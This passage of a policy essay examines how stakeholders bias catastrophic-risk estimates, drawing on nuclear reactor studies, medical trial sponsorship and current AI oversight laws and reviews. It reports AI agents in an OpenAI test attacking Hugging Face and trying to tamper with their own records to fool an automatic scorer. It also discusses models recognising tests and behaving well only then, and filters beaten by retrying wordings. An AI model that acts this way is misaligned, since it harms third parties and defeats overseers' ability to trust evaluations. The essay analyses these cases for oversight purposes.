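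The larger restriction was on what METR could ask. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which was a fair question given the impossible tasks. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Anyone estimating the chance of another attack would need to know most of those things.

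METR had asked in principle for much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, such as being able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. In the July case, METR could not run the main model. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted AI companies to give investigators the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when it does not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

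### The American government's unpublished rules

A government can demand access that a non-profit has to ask for, but it has its own interests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating an officially voluntary 30-day period for the government to review advanced AI models before release. That month the administration also cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American AI company before a release.

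The administration finished the rules for these reviews in August but did not publish them. The Next Web reports that the tests of hacking ability are classified, as is the threshold that determines which models the rules cover. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the rules apply to "closed" models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term they do not clearly define, and exclude open models, which anyone can download. Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to find dangers before release, since a developer cannot take back a model that people have already copied.

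There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Those reasons apply much less to the threshold. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". Critics cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) worry that the government may be deciding which companies get a head start.

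OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on a draft. The AEC likewise showed the Brookhaven update to an industry committee but kept it from the public. In both cases, those who stood to gain most from lenient treatment knew more about the government's work than the people at risk did.

The public also lost a source of test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had become the government's main AI testing unit and published some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the center to pause publication while the administration implemented the executive order.

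The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they told the public very little. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In 1973 the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make the AEC release the Brookhaven update.

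The comparison with the AEC is imperfect, because the AEC had a legal duty to promote nuclear power and could refuse to license a reactor, while the AI reviews are formally voluntary. But the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and the administration wants light regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard".

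The government may also gain from overstating a danger. A finding that a model threatens national security gives officials a reason to control who uses it, and early access to a model that is good at hacking would be valuable to a government that conducts cyber operations. Without published tests or results, outsiders can't tell whether these interests have biased the findings, or in which direction.

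### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, Britain's main tester of AI models, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to the country. On the same day in February 2025, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced a partnership with Anthropic. That July, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in Britain and sharing technical information with the institute.

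The institute tests models before release, but the government set it up without legal power to demand a model or block a release. Like METR, it therefore needs the companies' goodwill, and its parent department has something like the AEC's conflict of interest. It has nevertheless published results unfavorable to the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

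The outside checkers are also connected to each other. METR says on its website that it partners with the British institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Sharing expertise probably improves all their work, but it makes their agreement less informative.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties fall on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes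 in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses these risks. With each new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results. These duties don't require a probability, so a grade such as "very low" is enough.

California's SB 53 also does not require an outside review. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its summary must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included audits.

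Companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These are the assessments most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, but an analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments removed them from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company the main duties cover.

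SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban could punish a company that hides what it knows, but it would do little about honest overconfidence, which was the main fault in the Rasmussen study's error bands. It may also encourage companies to stay vague, because "1 in 10,000" would be much easier to prove misleading than "very low".

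New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act exempts universities doing academic research (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also gives the state more say over how often companies report on internal use, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

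Both states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements are stricter than METR's practice in the Frontier Risk Report.

It is unclear whether either law would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that many of the July agents aimed to tamper with their own records, but to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. The agents were also in a test, but it was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.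 OpenAI would make the first decision about whether to report.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding on paper. It asks companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of the largest risks, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. It also calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company itself decides whether at least the first exception applies, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Companies send their full reports to that office, but the public may get only a summary.

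Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce these risks whether or not they sign. The act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
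| Risk estimate | Summary of assessments, in any form | Summary of assessments, in any form | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| Outside review | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

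### Promises and proposals

On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that a safety group complained the agreement was too weak. The complaint is fair, because a company can skip the test it is most likely to fail if it decides when outside testing is appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

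Nine days later, Newsom proposed that California make outside oversight mandatory. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that the plan would also set basic safety standards and give the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. The plan is not yet law.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have passed laws on advanced AI. Congress could override these laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

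## How to produce, review and discount an estimate whose author has a stake

The laws in California and New York let AI companies choose how to estimate catastrophic risk, so readers will still have to judge estimates whose authors have a stake in the answer. Earlier estimates suggest where to look for the influence of that stake.

| Estimate and author | Stake | Where the interest showed | Reviewers | What changed |
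|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957, by Brookhaven for the AEC | The AEC promoted nuclear power but also wanted an insurance law | Choice of question: how bad, not how likely | A committee of AEC officials | Congress passed the law, and the figures stood |
| The update of 1964–65, by the same laboratory | The AEC no longer needed a worse figure | Decision not to publish | AEC officials and an industry committee | The AEC sent Congress a two-page letter instead |
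| Rasmussen study, 1975, for the AEC and then the NRC | The AEC wanted to reassure the public | Executive Summary | Government staff and outside groups, then the Lewis Committee | The cancer estimate rose sevenfold before publication, and the NRC disowned the summary in 1979 |
| Shuttle risk before 1986, by NASA managers | Funding and launch schedules | The figure itself | A presidential inquiry, after *Challenger* | NASA later put the risk of early flights at about 1 in 10 |
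| LHC safety review, 2008, mostly by CERN physicists | Their employer's experiment | Wording that grew stronger at each stage | CERN's scientific advisers | CERN went ahead |
| Risk report of February 2026, by Anthropic | Anthropic sells the models | Staff survey and its summary | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Anthropic raised some grades in August |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026, by METR | METR needs companies' access and donors' money | Redactions and omitted claims | The four companies saw a draft | METR made minor edits |

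In most of these cases, the interest is easier to see in what surrounds the calculation, such as the summary, than in the calculation itself. The exception is the Shuttle, where NASA's managers relied on judgement rather than a calculation. Analysts have to defend each assumption in a calculation to colleagues, which limits what they can do, but an official can drop a qualification from a summary without contradicting any of the numbers.

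These seven cases are a poor sample because people remember them for the arguments they caused. A bias in a calculation is also harder to detect than a reassuring summary. Medical researchers have studied the same problem with far more data.

### What researchers have measured in medicine

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

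Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 37 per cent. If 60 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm, because only four papers covered the question.

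The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing which treatment each patient receives. But their conclusions agreed with their results 17 per cent less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question and the choice of which results to report.

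Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay for more trials of drugs that they already have good reason to think will work. Cochrane's reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings.

*Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* avoids some of this difficulty. A network meta-analysis combines existing trials to compare several treatments. The researchers matched 25 sets of industry-sponsored results with 25 similar sets from other sources. All of the sponsored sets came with favourable conclusions, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Yet the 18 pairs that reported comparable numbers showed no important difference in the size of the benefit. As in the Rasmussen study, the interest is easier to see in the written conclusions than in the numbers.

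### Why the medical figures do not transfer

Adding 27 per cent to a company's risk estimate would misuse Cochrane's figure, which measures how often studies favoured a product rather than how far an estimate is from the truth. Raising the Rasmussen study's core-melt rate by 27 per cent would change it from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 16,000 per reactor-year, but later experience suggests that the original rate was too low by a factor of 3 to 5. NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of about 1,500.

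The size of the effect also varies a great deal within medicine:

- In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the benefit. Only 12 per cent of the trials had no industry funding, however, so the comparison was weak.
- In animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, researchers without industry money found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. But 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, against 21 of 28 others.
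- In nutrition research, studies that industry had fully funded were seven times as likely to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion, according to a survey cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025).
- In research on whether cancer drugs are worth their price, *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* cites a report that linked conflicts of interest to a 40-fold greater likelihood of a favourable answer.

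These ratios measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, it is suggestive that the largest comes from cost-effectiveness research, where the answer depends on many assumptions the analyst chooses. A model of catastrophic risk is more like this research than like a drug trial, in which researchers count how many patients recover.

AI risk estimates also lack a good comparison group. Medical researchers can compare a company's trial with a university's trial of the same drug. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data outsiders would need to study their products, and pay for much of the research. Few outsiders can independently estimate the risk from a model that only the company's staff can use.

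### Where AI differs from reactors

The lessons of the reactor studies also need some adjustment for AI, because an AI model has no equivalent of the pumps and valves whose failure rates Rasmussen's team could look up. Even counting a language model's failures is hard because, as Jackson and colleagues note, it can make mistakes that aren't visible in its output.

AI models also change too fast for reviews at the old pace. The Lewis Committee took 14 months and reported almost three years after the Rasmussen study came out. An AI company may replace its leading model several times in that period. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to how fast AI changes, and add that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems.

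Deliberate misuse changes the arithmetic. Suppose a filter fails to stop 1 in 100 ways of wording a dangerous request. Someone who tries one wording at random gets through 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries 200 wordings gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The attacker can then tell others which wording worked. Reactors can be attacked too, and Lewis and colleagues listed acts of violence among the events that could disable several safeguards at once. But most of the failures in the Rasmussen study were accidents, such as a pump breaking, which do not happen more often because someone is looking for weak points.

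A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. If testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour, they can use the rule of three to rule out a rate above about 3 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative and the limit rises to about 3 in 100, though the testers may not know which 100 those were.

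AI companies can copy a model and test it thousands of times, whereas reactor engineers could not melt down a thousand reactors to find out how often the containment building held. Repeated tests would be excellent evidence about some AI risks if testers could make them realistic enough. Until then, AI companies have to rely on judgement more than reactor engineers did, and a stake in the result can affect a judgement more easily than a count.

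### Discounting with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone reports, that a system is unsafe. Let *a* be the chance that the author reports "safe" when the system is safe, and *b* the chance that the author reports "safe" when it is unsafe. After a report of "safe", the chance that the system is unsafe is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

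If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, *p* is 10 per cent. An author who correctly reports "safe" for 95 per cent of the 900 safe systems makes 855 such reports. The table shows how the result depends on what the author reports about the 100 unsafe systems.

| Share of unsafe systems the author calls safe | False "safe" reports | True "safe" reports | Chance of danger after a "safe" report |
|---|---|---|---|
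| 5% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

In the last row, the author calls 95 per cent of both safe and unsafe systems safe, so the report carries no information and the reader's estimate of the danger stays at 10 per cent. Even if the author called every unsafe system safe, the estimate would rise only to 10.5 per cent. A stake by itself therefore does not justify treating a company's reassurance as a sign that it has something to hide, as people sometimes do.

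Estimating *b* is the hard part. To do it, a reader can ask what the author would probably have published if the system had been dangerous. Anthropic's staff survey was little help with this, because its lowest answer category covered every probability below 50 per cent.

Review makes false reassurance less common. In the middle row, a reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the false "safe" reports without rejecting any true ones would leave ten false reports beside the 855 true ones, and the chance of danger would fall from 5.5 to 1.2 per cent. If the reviewer depended on the author and caught only 20 per cent, it would fall to 4.5 per cent. An outside review is therefore much more useful when the reviewer is free to disagree.

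The result also depends on the starting figure. Suppose, for illustration, that two readers start at 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, the figures of the concerned and skeptical groups in the AI forecasting study. A "safe" report from the author in the middle row would move them to about 12 per cent and 0.06 per cent. Both would roughly halve their estimates, but they would disagree as much as before.

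The operating record of reactors at least ruled out some starting figures, but most of the starting figures available for AI catastrophe come from people with stakes of their own. A reader who discounts a company's estimate therefore falls back on a figure that may need discounting too.

### Statements against interest

An author's stake in a low figure makes a reassurance weaker evidence, but it can make a warning stronger evidence. For example, an author who gains from a low figure might call 99.5 per cent of safe systems safe, along with half of the unsafe ones. Among the 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, this author would give 50 correct warnings and between four and five false ones, so a system that received a warning would have a 92 per cent chance of being unsafe. An author with no stake who judged 95 per cent of safe systems and 95 per cent of unsafe ones correctly would give 95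 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so the chance would be 68 per cent.

The warning carries weight because the author rarely raises false alarms. If the stake made the author miss dangers but the author still raised false alarms about 5 per cent of safe systems, a warning would mean a 53 per cent chance of danger, compared with 68 per cent if the warning came from a disinterested author.

The Rasmussen study's core-melt figure is a good example of a statement against interest. Anthropic's higher grades in August 2026 are a weaker example because the company has legal reasons to disclose risks.

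Admitting uncertainty can also serve an author's interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* notes that a company can protect itself by presenting results as more uncertain than they are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that an industry facing regulation gains when doubt about a risk delays action. A claim that nobody can estimate a risk may be true and still benefit whoever makes it.

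The same test applies to people who gain from high figures. Suppose a campaigner warns about 99.5 per cent of unsafe systems and half of the safe ones. The campaigner's warning raises the chance of danger only from 10 to 18 per cent. If the campaigner calls a system safe, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, a stronger reassurance than the disinterested author could give. When Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists agreed that the Lewis review had not proved reactors unsafe, his concession deserved more weight than the same statement from a utility would have.

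METR's position is harder to judge because its need for donors and its need for access to the companies give it opposing incentives, and an outsider cannot tell which is stronger. METR said in its November 2025 report that it was seeking funding, and in its June 2026 report to supporters it called its Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims is easier to interpret, because admitting this made METR look less independent.

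### Judging the author instead of the argument

Discounting an estimate because its author has a stake may look like an ad hominem fallacy, rejecting an argument because of who made it. That objection is correct about any step that a reader can check. A proof is just as valid if a tobacco company publishes it. Once somebody had worked through the Rasmussen study's control-rod calculation and found that the square root was wrong, it no longer mattered who had paid for the study.

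Most readers of a risk estimate cannot check it, so they have to rely on the author's word. The author's motives are therefore relevant to how far they should believe the estimate. Courts likewise let lawyers ask whether a witness stands to gain, and the jury may still believe a witness who does.

An author's stake can matter even when every step of the estimate looks sound, because readers can check only what the author included. The Rasmussen team's section on quality assurance never appeared in the study, so readers could not check it for mistakes. The more an author has disclosed, and the more freely others have searched for omissions, the less readers should discount the estimate because of the author's stake.

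An author's interest doesn't prove an estimate wrong, so reviewers should still check the estimate after finding the interest. Adrian Kent had received support from CERN while criticising physicists' safety estimates, and readers could check his multiplication for themselves. Dismissing a whole side as an industry, whether nuclear or "Doomer", means ignoring whatever its members know.

Readers can make allowances only for interests they know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a well-known article on AI policy did not disclose business affiliations held by five of its 17 authors, including a senior post at Meta. The article's arguments may still be right, but disclosure takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for omitting it.

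### What to settle before the calculation

Readers can guard against false confidence by discounting a bad estimate, but authors have to produce a better one to recover the information it lost.

Before making an estimate, an author should publish which event it will cover, over what period, and how much risk would be too much. Otherwise the author may change the question after seeing an unwelcome answer, as AEC officials tried to do with the Brookhaven update. According to Ziosi and colleagues, established risk standards already put this step before the analysis. A safety goal can be as simple as requiring that no single failure cause a death.

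However, a question chosen early may turn out to be poor, as Anthropic's first threshold for automated research did. Authors should be free to change a definition, but in the first report after the change they should give the result under both the old and new definitions. This takes extra work but keeps successive reports comparable.

The error band should appear beside the main figure wherever that figure is given. A company that cannot defend a single number can still give a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Lewis and colleagues warned against pressure to quantify what nobody can quantify, and thought analysts in such cases should state the limits of their knowledge. Giving a wide range has real drawbacks, since it may embarrass a company or give its opponents something to quote, but the phrase "very low" covers at least as wide a range without showing readers how wide it is.

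Starting early also helps. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers formally introduced them in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that people writing safety cases for AI usually start once a model exists, then try to show that it did nothing dangerous in tests.

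They compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during testing. Aircraft makers must also show how their design decisions reduced the danger. A safety case begun after the important decisions can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Starting the safety case earlier would slow development, and the developer would still write it.

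### Workings and summaries

The best way to make an author's stake matter less is to publish the source of each number, the reasons for each judgement and enough detail for a specialist to repeat the calculation. Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to make all their value judgements visible, keep the supporting documents and give them to responsible reviewers.

The main drawback of this rule is that some details would help attackers or thieves. An author can often publish the structure of the model and a range for each step, and give the dangerous details only to reviewers. In the public version, the author should state what they removed and how much the result depends on it.

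Reviewers must then protect the confidential information they receive. METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of unreleased models, which they discuss using codenames. Restricting access reduces leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

The summary needs the same care as the calculation, because most people will read nothing else. It should give the same range as the main report, with the same definition of the harm. Several reviewers of the Rasmussen study asked the staff to correct the graphs in the Executive Summary to show where the lines for other hazards changed from recorded accidents to extrapolation, but Lewis and colleagues report that the staff did not. An author could prevent this by letting the reviewers approve the summary, or by asking one of them to write it.

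A faithful summary is duller, and journalists may quote only the frightening end of the range. The AEC worried about that in 1965, with some justification. But readers who see the full range can use it to correct a one-sided headline, which they can't do with only a reassuring comparison.

### Access and money for reviewers

Reviewers need to see the evidence, talk to the people who produced it and publish what they find. The author may reasonably remove dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but should not be able to block the review. A company that can't block a review might show reviewers less, but the experience so far is mildly encouraging. METR reports that it had both more direct access and more editorial independence in its four-company assessment than in its earlier work.

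That assessment still allowed companies to leave silently. Future agreements could require the reviewer to announce at the start which companies are taking part, so that everyone would notice if one left. Some companies would then refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and only a law would make them join.

A reviewer should also be free to make a separate estimate. Someone who only checks the author's argument can find its errors but may miss what it omits. METR's website now lists an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. METR had found the company's own February argument on this subject inadequate. The site also lists evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without any company involvement. Such evaluations are easiest for models that anyone can download, which are usually not the most powerful ones.

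An estimate should be funded by someone with no stake in the answer or, failing that, by several parties who want different answers. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of heavily cited trials with only industry funding and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. This gap is consistent with mixed funding reducing bias but does not prove it, because sponsors may choose different trials to fund alone.

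Governments could charge AI companies a fee to fund reviews and have a separate body choose and pay the reviewers. That body would need some protection from ministers as well as from companies, because a government may also want a particular result. It would also need a good deal of money. NUREG-1150 cost $17 million and covered five reactors, which changed much less from year to year than AI models do.

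The shortage of experts may be harder to solve than the shortage of money. Human error was central to the Rasmussen study, but even the Lewis Committee had no specialist in it and had to rely heavily on outside advice for that part of its review. In AI, Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to keep up with new models, read companies' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

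A ban on reviewers with any past connection to the industry would make the shortage of reviewers worse. A more practical policy is to disclose the connections, include people with opposing views and bar anyone negotiating for a job with the author. Somebody other than the author should choose the panel. These rules would still exclude some of the best-qualified people, because AI companies employ so many of them. Reviewers would also sometimes have to learn a system from the people they were reviewing.

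### Answering the critics

An author should publish a list of the reviewers' criticisms with an answer to each one, which may be that the critic is wrong. Rasmussen's team directly answered the EPA's objection about reactor operators, but it answered other criticisms in groups or not at all, and later readers had trouble telling which of those it had resolved.

This takes time, and hostile critics can waste a great deal of it. After seeing this happen in the review of the Rasmussen study, Lewis and colleagues advised separating technical comments from social ones at the outset. An independent editor should do the sorting, because the author might classify an awkward technical point as a social one.

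The editor could also ask how far each criticism would move the estimate if it were right. A criticism that would push the figure outside its published error band needs an answer before anyone relies on the estimate, while corrections to misprints can wait. If an AI company publishes a new report every few months, some criticisms will still be unanswered when the next report comes out. Those criticisms should carry over to the new report so that the company can't escape them by publishing again.
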